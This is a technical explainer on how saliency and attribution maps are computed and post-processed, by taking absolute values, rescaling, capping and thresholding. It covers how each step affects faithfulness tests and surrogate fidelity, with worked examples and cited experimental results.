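# Thresholding and sparsifying saliency maps: effects on explanation quality and on surrogate fidelity

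## Saliency maps, surrogates and what is done to a map before it is used

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part mattered to one output of a machine learning model. The parts may be pixels or patches of an image, words in a sentence, or time steps in a recording. If a network labels a photograph "tiger cat", the map for that label scores every pixel, and displaying the scores as colours lets a viewer check whether the high ones fall on the cat. Many papers call the map an attribution map and the procedure that produces it an attribution method.

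Such maps can expose faults in a model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found from its maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

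Researchers also use the scores to build a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. Whatever the purpose, they usually alter the map before using it, for example by taking absolute values, rescaling, blurring or removing low scores. Any such change is called post-processing.

### How the scores arise

The simplest attribution method uses gradients. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel affects the output. Near any given image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their maps from these derivatives, which can be computed in one backward pass through the network.

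A gradient describes the response to a tiny change, and that misleads where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one variable. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the whole output. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that represents absence (for images, often a black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

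$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so that a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of that difference.

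SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also divides a model's output among the input features, using the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages that change over every possible order. The scores again sum to the output, minus the expected output when no feature is known.

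Two methods can disagree even when the attributions from each sum to the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, while averaging over the orders in which the variables can be switched from baseline to input gives each variable a half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that each proof singling out Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

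Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets every negative sum to zero. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the resulting map had only 14 by 14 cells.

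Aggregated attention is available only for transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image models. Each layer of a transformer has several "heads", and each head has a table of attention weights that determine how strongly each position draws on every other. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combined these tables using attention rollout. They averaged the heads in each layer, averaged the result with an identity matrix (because each layer also passes its input straight through), and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers. On a grammar task, they compared the final-layer scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13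 for rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists components that rollout leaves out, including the value projections, the normalisation layers and the feed-forward blocks, so rollout captures only one of several channels of influence.

### From raw scores to a usable map

Raw scores seldom have the right shape for the next step. A colour image yields three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three in absolute value. Attention scores have to be combined across heads and layers, and rollout is only one way to do this. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, took either the sum or the maximum over heads and over layers, in either order, which gives eight possible maps.

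A negative score may mean that a part of the input counted against the output. Some researchers keep the negative score, some set it to zero, and some take its absolute value. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that signed and absolute scores are both common, although they highlight noticeably different regions of the same image. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tried all three treatments on 14 attribution methods in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, and no treatment was consistently best.

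Rescaling then brings the scores into a fixed range. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) enlarged a 14 by 14 rollout map to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation, then set the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The resulting map has 256 times as many values as the method computed, and its zero marks the least attended spot, which may still have received some attention. *AttributionLab* (2023) instead divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one. It rescales the scores because one of its evaluation metrics, recall (the share of the truly relevant features that a map recovers), could otherwise exceed 1.

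Smoothing replaces each score with an average over its neighbourhood. Thresholding, or cutting, discards every score below a chosen value or rank, and the parts whose scores remain are called the kept set. A hard threshold leaves the remaining scores unchanged or sets them all to 1. Sparsifying is the broader term for making most scores zero, either by thresholding or by applying a penalty while the method computes the map.

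*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a study of brain scans, applied nearly the whole chain of processing steps. It took absolute values, smoothed them with a Gaussian kernel 4 mm wide at half its height, divided each map by its 99th-percentile value, and tried thresholds at the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The order matters because smoothing before taking absolute values would have partly cancelled neighbouring positive and negative scores, and a region of strong but mixed signals could have faded from the map.

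The line between an attribution method and its post-processing is also not always clear, because some methods include steps that could count as post-processing. Grad-CAM removes negative values, and the map that Simonyan and colleagues defined in 2013 takes absolute values. In the same paper, they used thresholds to draw a box around an object, treating pixels above the 95% quantile of the scores as samples of the object and pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background.

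### Magnitudes, rank order and kept set

A saliency map contains three kinds of information: the magnitudes and signs of the scores, the rank order of the parts, and, after a cut, the set of parts kept. For example, suppose an image is divided into six regions and a model's output is exactly the sum of the scores of the regions present.

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
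| Score | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The output is 0.80 with all six regions present and 0 with none. Hiding only A lowers it to 0.30, and hiding only F raises it to 1.00. Each region contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present, so the map is correct by construction, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both measured from the empty image, return exactly these scores.

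Doubling every score leaves the rank order unchanged, so a cut that keeps the top two regions still returns A and B. But the scores now add up to 1.60, twice the model's output. The doubled map is as good as the original for picking out the top regions, but wrong if the scores are supposed to add up to the output.

| Use of the map | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| Heat map for a human viewer | Magnitudes relative to the largest score |
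| Masking test, which hides parts in order of their scores and records how the output changes | Rank order |
| Box around an object, or overlap with a region that people have marked | Kept set |
| Training a new model on the surviving inputs | Kept set |
| Additive surrogate for one prediction | Magnitudes and signs |
| Surrogate pooled from many maps | Magnitudes that are comparable from one input to the next |

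Masking tests show the dependence on rank most clearly. One test in *Learn to Rank* (2026) removes the most-attributed or least-attributed regions step by step and tracks the classifier's accuracy, so two maps that rank the regions identically get identical results. Simonyan and colleagues also set out to rank pixels. Localisation scores, which measure agreement with a marked region, vary more in what they take from the map. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece, so the result depends on which points are kept. In another, they checked only whether the single highest point fell on the object.

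A percentile threshold depends only on the rank order of the scores, but a threshold set at a fraction of the maximum score depends on their magnitudes, so one extreme score can push all the others below it.

The hardest requirement for an attribution method is that the magnitudes of its scores be meaningful. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) ask whether an input with a score of 8 is twice as relevant as one with a score of 4, and whether a 5 means the same in one sample as in another. They also report that many methods gave scores above zero to inputs with no bearing on the class. If so, zero is not a natural threshold.

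### Faithfulness and fidelity

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model relied on. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ask that an explanation identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map that highlights a tumour may look right but is unfaithful if the model hardly used the tumour, while a faithful map may highlight an irrelevant marking because the model used it. A map can also be faithful to an inaccurate model. Their breast-scan classifier was right in 57% of test cases, and a faithful map would have to show the regions it relied on even when it was wrong.

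Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the original model's outputs. For a classifier, Schwenke and Atzmueller's 2023 paper defines it as the share of equal predictions,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} eq(M(X), I(X)),$$

where M is the original model, I the surrogate, D the set of inputs, and eq equals 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs the usual measure is explained variance, R², which reaches 1 when the surrogate matches the original exactly.

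Explanation quality and surrogate fidelity can each be high when the other is low. A surrogate for the six-region model that returns 0.80 for every input has perfect fidelity on complete images but gives no information about any region. The doubled map sorts the regions perfectly, but an additive surrogate that uses its scores differs from the full output by 0.80.

Much of the literature does not distinguish "fidelity" from "faithfulness". *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that many recent works treat them as synonyms. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the model's internal mechanisms, which is faithfulness in the sense above, and *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a measure of faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee did the reverse, using "faithfulness" for how closely a surrogate matches its model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adopts this usage for any explanation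 that can simulate the output. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) mixes the terms in a single passage, defining fidelity as how well an explanation approximates predictions and then listing faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimation as measures of it. Readers therefore have to check what the researchers compared to obtain a reported "fidelity" score.

In the six-region example, the map has no error to remove, so no alteration can make it more accurate. Maps of real networks do contain error, which comes from the baseline, the path, the coarse grid or the parts of the network that the method skips, and a step that removes some of it makes the map more accurate. But a step can also raise a map's score just by reshaping the map to suit the test. The brain-scan researchers gave both kinds of reason for their percentile cut, which was meant to remove residual noise and improve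 localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues defended removing negative values partly because localisation got worse without it, but this also removes regions like F, which lower the output and are part of what the model relied on.

Scores alone cannot show whether post-processing has made a map a better account of the model or has only raised its score. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: unnatural inputs created by the test, faults in the model, and faults in the attribution method. Post-processing adds a fourth influence on the result. So for each processing step, the question is when each of the two outcomes occurs.

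## Taking absolute values, rescaling and capping

Several common steps change the scores in a saliency map without removing any part of the input from the map. Some only stretch the scale, while others change the order of the parts and therefore the result of any test that depends on rank. The six-region example, which starts with a correct map, shows the difference.

| Step | A | B | C | D and E | F | Rank order |
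|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.20 | A, B, C, D/E, F |
| Absolute value | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | F moves to third |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | Same |
| Squaring | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | F moves to third |
| Division by the maximum | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 | Same |
| Lowest to 0, highest to 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 | Same |
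| Cap at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.20 | A and B tie |

Taking absolute values moves F from last place to third. A researcher who keeps three regions now gets A, B and F instead of A, B and C, and the model's output on the kept set is 0.60 instead of 0.90. The set with F is right if the researcher wants the regions that the model relied on, and the set with C is right if they want the regions that raised the output. The absolute scores add up to 1.20, so they no longer sum to the output of 0.80.

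Setting negatives to zero preserves the order here because only one region is negative. If several were negative, they would all tie at zero, and a region that strongly lowers the output would look the same as one with no effect.

Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values but widens the relative gaps between them. A cut at half the maximum keeps A and B in the original map but only A in the squared one. The timing of the squaring also matters. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the input, and its variant SmoothGrad-squared squares each map before averaging. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so a pixel whose gradient switches between +1 and −1 can score 0 under SmoothGrad and 1 under SmoothGrad-squared. The variant later did well in retraining tests.

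Shifting all scores so that the lowest is 0 preserves their order but moves the zero point. A cut at 30% of the maximum keeps A and B before the shift and everything except F after it. A percentile cap creates ties only at the top. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a cap at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same highest score. A cut that keeps the top 5% still returns the same pixels, but a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object has no definite answer because so many pixels are tied.

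With colour images, a researcher has to decide how to treat signs earlier, when merging each pixel's three channel scores. Suppose one pixel has scores of 0.4, −0.4 and 0, and another has 0.3 in every channel. Adding the scores gives 0 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, and adding their absolute values gives 0.8 and 0.9. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 0.4 and 0.3, so only this method ranks the first pixel higher.

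### What a negative score means

Whether the sign is worth keeping depends partly on the attribution method. A negative score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients means that a part of the input lowered the output relative to the reference point, whereas a negative gradient means only that raising the pixel's value slightly would lower the output. If a network recognises black cats, the cat's pixels may well have negative gradients, because brightening them makes the cat less black.

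*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) compared positive-only, negative-only and absolute versions of five gradient-based methods. Its tests included deletion, which removes pixels from the highest score down, and insertion, which adds them to a blank image in the same order. Both track the model's confidence, and a good map gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. On 3,976 ImageNet photographs, maps made only from negative gradients had an insertion area 2% smaller and a deletion area 8% larger than the original maps, so the negative half alone found the important pixels almost as well as the full map. Absolute values improved insertion by 11% but worsened deletion by 5%. On skin-lesion images, no version changed either area by more than 4%. These figures are averages over the five methods, which include Integrated Gradients, so they do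 not separate the two meanings of a negative sign.

Schwenke and Atzmueller studied this question in 2025 with ANDOR, a family of datasets whose logic they knew. Each input is a short row of values, such as −1 for false and 1 for true. The values feed AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true here when exactly one of its inputs is true), and one further gate combines the results into the class. A separate block of inputs, which the researchers call baseline inputs, has no influence on the class. This is a different sense of "baseline" from the one in Integrated Gradients. The baseline inputs show what irrelevant inputs score on each map, so researchers don't have to assume that the score is zero.

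The researchers built 21 such datasets, generated every possible input for each, and trained small convolutional networks and transformers. They based their main results on models that reached 100% accuracy. Their main measure, "needed information below baseline", is the percentage of samples in which at least one needed input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. When an AND gate outputs true, all its inputs are needed, so a sample counts toward this percentage if the gate's two inputs score 0.6 and 0.1 and an irrelevant input scores 0.2. When the gate outputs false, only one of its false inputs is needed, because any false input is enough to make the output false.

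Negative scores can be kept, set to zero, or replaced by their absolute values. The table lists which of these three options gave each of the 14 attribution methods the lowest failure rate, averaged over the two classes.

| Best reading | Methods and failure rates (%) |
|---|---|
| As is | LRP-Rollout 34.8, LRP-Transformer 35.9, Grad-CAM 46.5, attention 48.1, Grad-CAM++ 50.4, SHAP-IQ 51.9, LRP-Transformer CLS 53.0 |
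| Cutoff | DeepLift 32.2, feature permutation 35.1, KernelSHAP 45.2, LRP-Full 46.0 |
| Absolute | Integrated Gradients 26.4, Guided Grad-CAM 27.6, deconvolution 31.9 |

(LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ estimate Shapley values.)

The three methods that did best with absolute values also have the three lowest failure rates, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a negative score can help to tell the classes apart. The other two rows are weaker evidence. Attention weights are never negative and Grad-CAM removes its own negatives, so all three readings give the same map. Also, as the measure is worded, the cutoff can never do worse than leaving the scores alone. Suppose a needed input scores −0.3 and the highest-scoring irrelevant input scores −0.1, which counts as a failure. After the cutoff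 both score 0, so the needed input is no longer below the other and the failure disappears, although the map now contains less information.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also chose each method's reading using the same measure they then reported, so the table shows every method at its best, which is a form of selection bias. They kept these readings for all their other measures, including those of information leaking through masked inputs. Even with this advantage, the best method failed on about a quarter of the samples.

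### Signed and absolute scores on audio and brain recordings

For real signals, nobody knows in advance which inputs are relevant, so researchers use masking tests, whose results depend on what replaces the masked parts. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, proposed replacing them with values from an adversarial copy of the input, which differs from the original by small changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. They replace either the highest-scoring parts first (MoRF) or the lowest-scoring parts first (LeRF) and track accuracy. They made the adversarial changes just large enough that replacing the whole input reduces accuracy to about chance.

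Their main score is the area between the two accuracy curves, divided by the total drop in accuracy under full replacement. A random ranking should score about 0, and a higher score means that the high-ranked parts mattered more. The researchers ran the test on three audio datasets and three sets of EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp), and compared their replacement with interpolation from neighbouring values and with zeros. For plain gradients, the scores changed as follows when they took absolute values:

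| Data and unit of masking | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio waveform | 0.007 → 0.261 | 0.015 → 0.078 | 0.010 → 0.108 |
| Audio spectrogram | 0.003 → 0.427 | 0.657 → 0.367 | 0.267 → 0.228 |
| EEG channels | 0.002 → 0.137 | 0.024 → 0.142 | 0.148 → 0.178 |
| EEG time windows | 0.007 → 0.048 | 0.014 → 0.102 | 0.187 → 0.395 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.258 → 0.145 | 0.232 → 0.203 | 0.718 → 0.489 |

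With adversarial values, signed gradients look no better than a random ranking in four of the five rows. On spectrograms, signed gradients do far better than absolute ones with interpolation. Hsieh and colleagues trust the adversarial result more, partly because random rankings scored closer to zero with adversarial values (0.001 on spectrograms, against 0.088 with interpolation).

The test has a tilt of its own, however. The adversarial procedure moves each value x_i in whichever direction raises the loss L. For a small change of size ε, the loss therefore rises by roughly

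$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

whatever the sign of the gradient. Ranking inputs by absolute gradient is close to ranking them by the damage that this replacement does. Setting a value to zero instead changes an output f by roughly −x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, in which the sign matters. The scores on EEG channels fit this account: with zeros as replacements, the signed product of gradient and input scored 0.488 and its absolute version 0.194, and for Integrated Gradients the figures were 0.500 and 0.207. A large part of the advantage of either version can thus come from the match between the map and the replacement.

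The waveform results are harder to dismiss, because absolute values did better than signed ones under all three replacements and for all four methods that had both versions. One likely reason is that each masked unit was a stretch of time with a combined score, in which positive and negative values cancel. The results varied widely across datasets and models, though, with a standard deviation of 0.170 around the 0.261.

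Absolute values did worst when the unit was a frequency. If a saliency signal swings between positive and negative at 10 Hz, taking absolute values flips each negative half upwards and produces twenty peaks a second, so the main frequency appears at 20 Hz. When the researchers masked the frequency at half each indicated value on one EEG dataset, the scores of several absolute versions rose. They treat this as a diagnostic check because real EEG mixes frequencies in more complicated ways. For images, they pooled the colour channels by absolute value beforehand, so they could not compare signed and absolute versions.

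### Display choices and the sanity-check dispute

A few extreme scores can make the rest of a heat map hard to see. If a single pixel scores a hundred times as high as the rest, dividing by the maximum turns nearly everything else black. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommended capping the scores at a high percentile to make the maps visually clearer, and found the 99th sufficient. A year later, such display choices became the subject of a dispute about whether saliency maps depend on the model at all.

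In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. They reported that the maps of random networks were similar to the originals, both visually and numerically. For the numerical comparison, they took absolute values and then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders.

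In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of Integrated Gradients, traced the result for that method to two choices in the analysis. They examined only MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits on a black background. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores every black pixel exactly 0 for any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Once all scores are absolute, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps.

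The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a share p of the pixels have unrelated positive scores in two maps and the rest are 0 in both, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}.$$

With half the pixels at zero this gives 0.86, and with 80% at zero it gives 0.98, although the maps agree only on where the background is. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. The remaining correlation came largely from the input, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's brightness. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0. They stressed that these results showed only that the test had not proved such methods untrustworthy, not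 that the methods were trustworthy.

The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), appeared later that year. It reported the correlation both with and without absolute values and added Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation with absolute values stayed high through many stages of randomisation, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. Without absolute values, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change however much of the network was random.

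The two sides therefore agree on the numerical results. Integrated Gradients scores do depend on the learned weights, and much of that dependence is in their signs. A picture of the scores' absolute values mostly shows the input. The warning against judging maps by eye still holds, but for Integrated Gradients it applies more to the display than to the scores.

The two groups still disagreed about magnitudes. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that this hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients, but argued that it would not affect how viewers perceive the maps. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that the sum of the scores approaches zero as the network becomes random, and that viewers cannot see this once each map is stretched to full contrast. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes the same problem in comparisons between images. If bananas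 fill one image and are absent from another, scaling each map by its own values weakens the scores in the first and amplifies trivial scores in the second, until the two maps look alike. The paper proposes scaling all maps by values taken from a large set of images. Both critiques give examples in which the picture loses information that the scores contain, but neither paper measured how much this misleads viewers.

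*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the sanity check for Integrated Gradients on Inception and again found a rank correlation near zero once the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a different task, in which each image contains more than one object, for example a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and according to the paper, the sanity checks give no reason to prefer one to the other. Whether a method passes can thus depend on the test images as well as on the treatment of signs.

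### Measures that depend on magnitude

Huang and Liu criticise the deletion and insertion tests for depending only on rank order, because a noisy map and a clean one can rank the pixels identically. Their measure, RCAP, restores the top-scoring pixels in stages and multiplies the model's confidence at each stage by those pixels' share of the map's total score. Any step that concentrates the scores in the top pixels raises that share. In the six-region example, the two highest regions have 67% of the total after taking absolute values and 86% after squaring, with no change in rank.

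The same thing happened in their experiments. Their method can scale down pixels whose gradients vary little when noise is added to the image. Its strongest setting raised RCAP on ImageNet by 42%, from 0.309 to 0.438, while the insertion area went from 0.684 to 0.682 and the deletion area from 0.108 to 0.104. The maps became cleaner, as intended, but were hardly better at showing which pixels the model relied on.

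Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), uses magnitudes in a stricter way. Despite its name it measures faithfulness. It subtracts a random change I from the input x, uses the map Φ to predict the resulting drop in the output, and takes the squared error, averaged over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

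A map in the wrong units does badly even if its proportions are perfect. Gradients, scores divided by their maximum and attention weights are all in different units, so comparing their raw infidelities mostly compares scales. The solution is to multiply each map by the factor β that suits it best. Write a for the predicted drop IᵀΦ and Δ for the actual drop. The infidelity of the scaled map is then

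$$\mathbb{E}[(\beta a - \Delta)^2] = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2] - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[a\Delta] + \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

This is a parabola in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point and the error that remains there:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}, \qquad \text{remaining infidelity} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\Delta]^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}.$$

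In the six-region example, if each change hides every region with probability one half, the values are:

| Map | Raw infidelity | β* | Infidelity after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0.259 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.020 | 0.85 | 0.013 |
| Absolute values | 0.080 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
| Squared | 0.085 | 2.02 | 0.026 |

The doubled map has the worst raw infidelity in the table, equal to that of a blank map of zeros, although its only error is its scale. Scaling corrects it completely, but no factor can correct the absolute map, because F still has the wrong sign. The absolute map has lower infidelity than the squared map before scaling but higher infidelity afterwards, because squaring makes F's wrong contribution small relative to A's.

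The factor must be positive, because otherwise a map with every sign reversed would get β* = −1 and a perfect score. If each input gets its own factor, the result no longer shows whether scores are comparable across inputs.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Multiplying a saliency map by a constant adds no information about the model. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) claimed that their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, does more than that. They had tested common attribution methods on synthetic series with several features per time step, such as readings from different sensors, and had chosen where to put the informative values. The methods often identified the informative time steps but not the informative features within them.

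Their procedure masks each time step in turn, recomputes the saliency map, and takes the total change in the map as the relevance of that step. For each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, it then masks the features one at a time and measures their relevance in the same way. The final score of a feature at a time step is the step's relevance multiplied by the feature's. They reported substantial improvements in precision (the share of highlighted values that were informative) and recall.

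Despite its name, the procedure is closer to a new attribution method than to a rescaling. It can reorder the map completely, and it needs at least one additional map for every time step, which takes a lot of computation for long series. Because each of those maps comes from a new run of the model, the procedure can in principle correct real errors, which a change of units cannot do. But it measures how much masking changes the map rather than the output, so it has some of the same faults as the underlying attribution method, and it is also affected by any artefacts of the masked inputs.

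The reported gains also depend on saliency maps matching where the researchers placed the signal, and a match is evidence about the model only if the model used that signal. Later comparisons have done little to settle the matter. Temporal Saliency Rescaling was not among the 14 methods that Schwenke and Atzmueller tested on ANDOR or the ten attribution variants that Hsieh and colleagues tested on audio and EEG.

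## Rules for where to cut

The steps described so far leave every part of the input in the map. A threshold removes some of them, and the choice of rule affects which ones survive even when the map is correct. Five rules give three different kept sets for the six-region example:

| Rule | Cutoff | Kept set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of the maximum | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| Top third | Two regions | A, B |
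| At least the signed mean | 0.133 | A, B |
| Otsu's method | Between 0.10 and 0.30 | A, B |
| Smallest set with 80% of the absolute total | 0.96 out of 1.20 | A, B, F |

The set with only A and B reproduces the model's full output of 0.80, but only because C, D and E together cancel F.

### Fractions of the maximum and fixed percentages

The first rule keeps part i if

$$s_i \ge \alpha \max_j s_j.$$

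Cutting at a fixed fraction α of the highest score assumes that this score is a reliable reference point and that unimportant parts fall below the same fraction of it in every map. The rule is common in weakly supervised object localisation, which locates objects using a classifier trained only on image labels. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.2 as the usual value of α. *Semantic-Aware Graph Matching Mechanism for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2023) also uses 0.2, described as "empirically set". *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 0.35, and *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) uses 0.45 for radar images.

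The same α can keep different regions depending on how the map is scaled. Choe and colleagues found that some researchers divide each map by its maximum, while others also shift its lowest score to 0. In the six-region example, adding the shift keeps more regions.

A single outlier can also change which regions a rule keeps. If an artefact raises E's score from 0.05 to 2.00, the 20% cutoff rises to 0.40, and the kept set changes from A, B and C to A and E. If E scored 3.00, it would be the only region kept. The top-third rule would keep E and A in both cases, so the artefact would displace only one region, however high its score.

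A percentile or top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring parts of the input, where k is a fixed share of the total. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, whether the map shows a distant bird, a face that fills the frame or pure noise. Using this rule means assuming that the same share of every input matters. Ties are also a problem, because if 97% of a map is exactly zero, the top 5% must include some zeros, chosen arbitrarily.

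The right percentage also depends on how much background surrounds the object. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* tried lower percentiles on photographs than on brain scans because photographs contain less background. Simonyan and colleagues used percentile cuts only to collect sample pixels, so the cuts did not fix the object's area. A segmentation algorithm then used the colours of these samples to find the rest of the object.

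### Multiples of the mean and shares of the total

A third rule compares each score with the map's average and keeps part i if

$$s_i \ge \frac{c}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j.$$

The survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014) describes a cutoff at c times the mean score, with c = 2, for maps that predict which object in a picture stands out. If no score is negative, at most 1/c of the parts can reach c times the mean, because otherwise their scores would add up to more than the total. A cutoff at twice the mean therefore never keeps more than half of the image. If an object covers 60% of an image and its pixels all score 1 while the rest score 0, the cutoff is 1.2 and no pixels are kept. The rule relies on the important area being small. Adding a blank border to the image also lowers the cutoff.

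For signed scores that satisfy completeness, the mean is the change in output from the baseline divided by the number of parts, so a cutoff at the mean keeps the parts that contributed at least an equal share. With absolute values, the mean in the six-region example rises from 0.133 to 0.20, and region F just meets the cutoff.

A fourth rule sorts the parts by absolute score and keeps the smallest number k whose scores make up a share q of the total:

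$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}|s_{(j)}| \ge q\sum_{j=1}^{n}|s_j|.$$

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels that make up a fixed share of the total magnitude assumes that the magnitudes can be added meaningfully and that noise accounts for little of the sum. Suppose 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image score 1 and the rest score 0.05. The weak scores add up to 2,459, more than twice the total of the strong ones, so keeping 80% of the total takes about 36,000 pixels, or 72% of the image. A cutoff at 20% of the maximum keeps only the 1,000 strong pixels.

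*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) compared three of these rules on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers drew a box around the region left after each cut and counted an error if this box overlapped too little with the annotated one. They used separate images to choose the best setting for each combination of method and rule. Excitation backpropagation, one of the methods in the table, passes only positive contributions back through the network. Learned masks, the paper's own method, search for a small region whose removal suppresses the class score.

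| Method | Fraction of maximum (error) | Share of total (error) | Multiple of mean (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.25 (46.0%) | 0.10 (43.9%) | 5.0 (41.7%) |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.15 (46.1%) | 0.60 (38.7%) | 1.5 (39.0%) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 (48.1%) | 0.70 (48.0%) | 1.0 (47.5%) |
| Learned masks | 0.10 (44.0%) | 0.95 (43.1%) | 0.5 (43.2%) |

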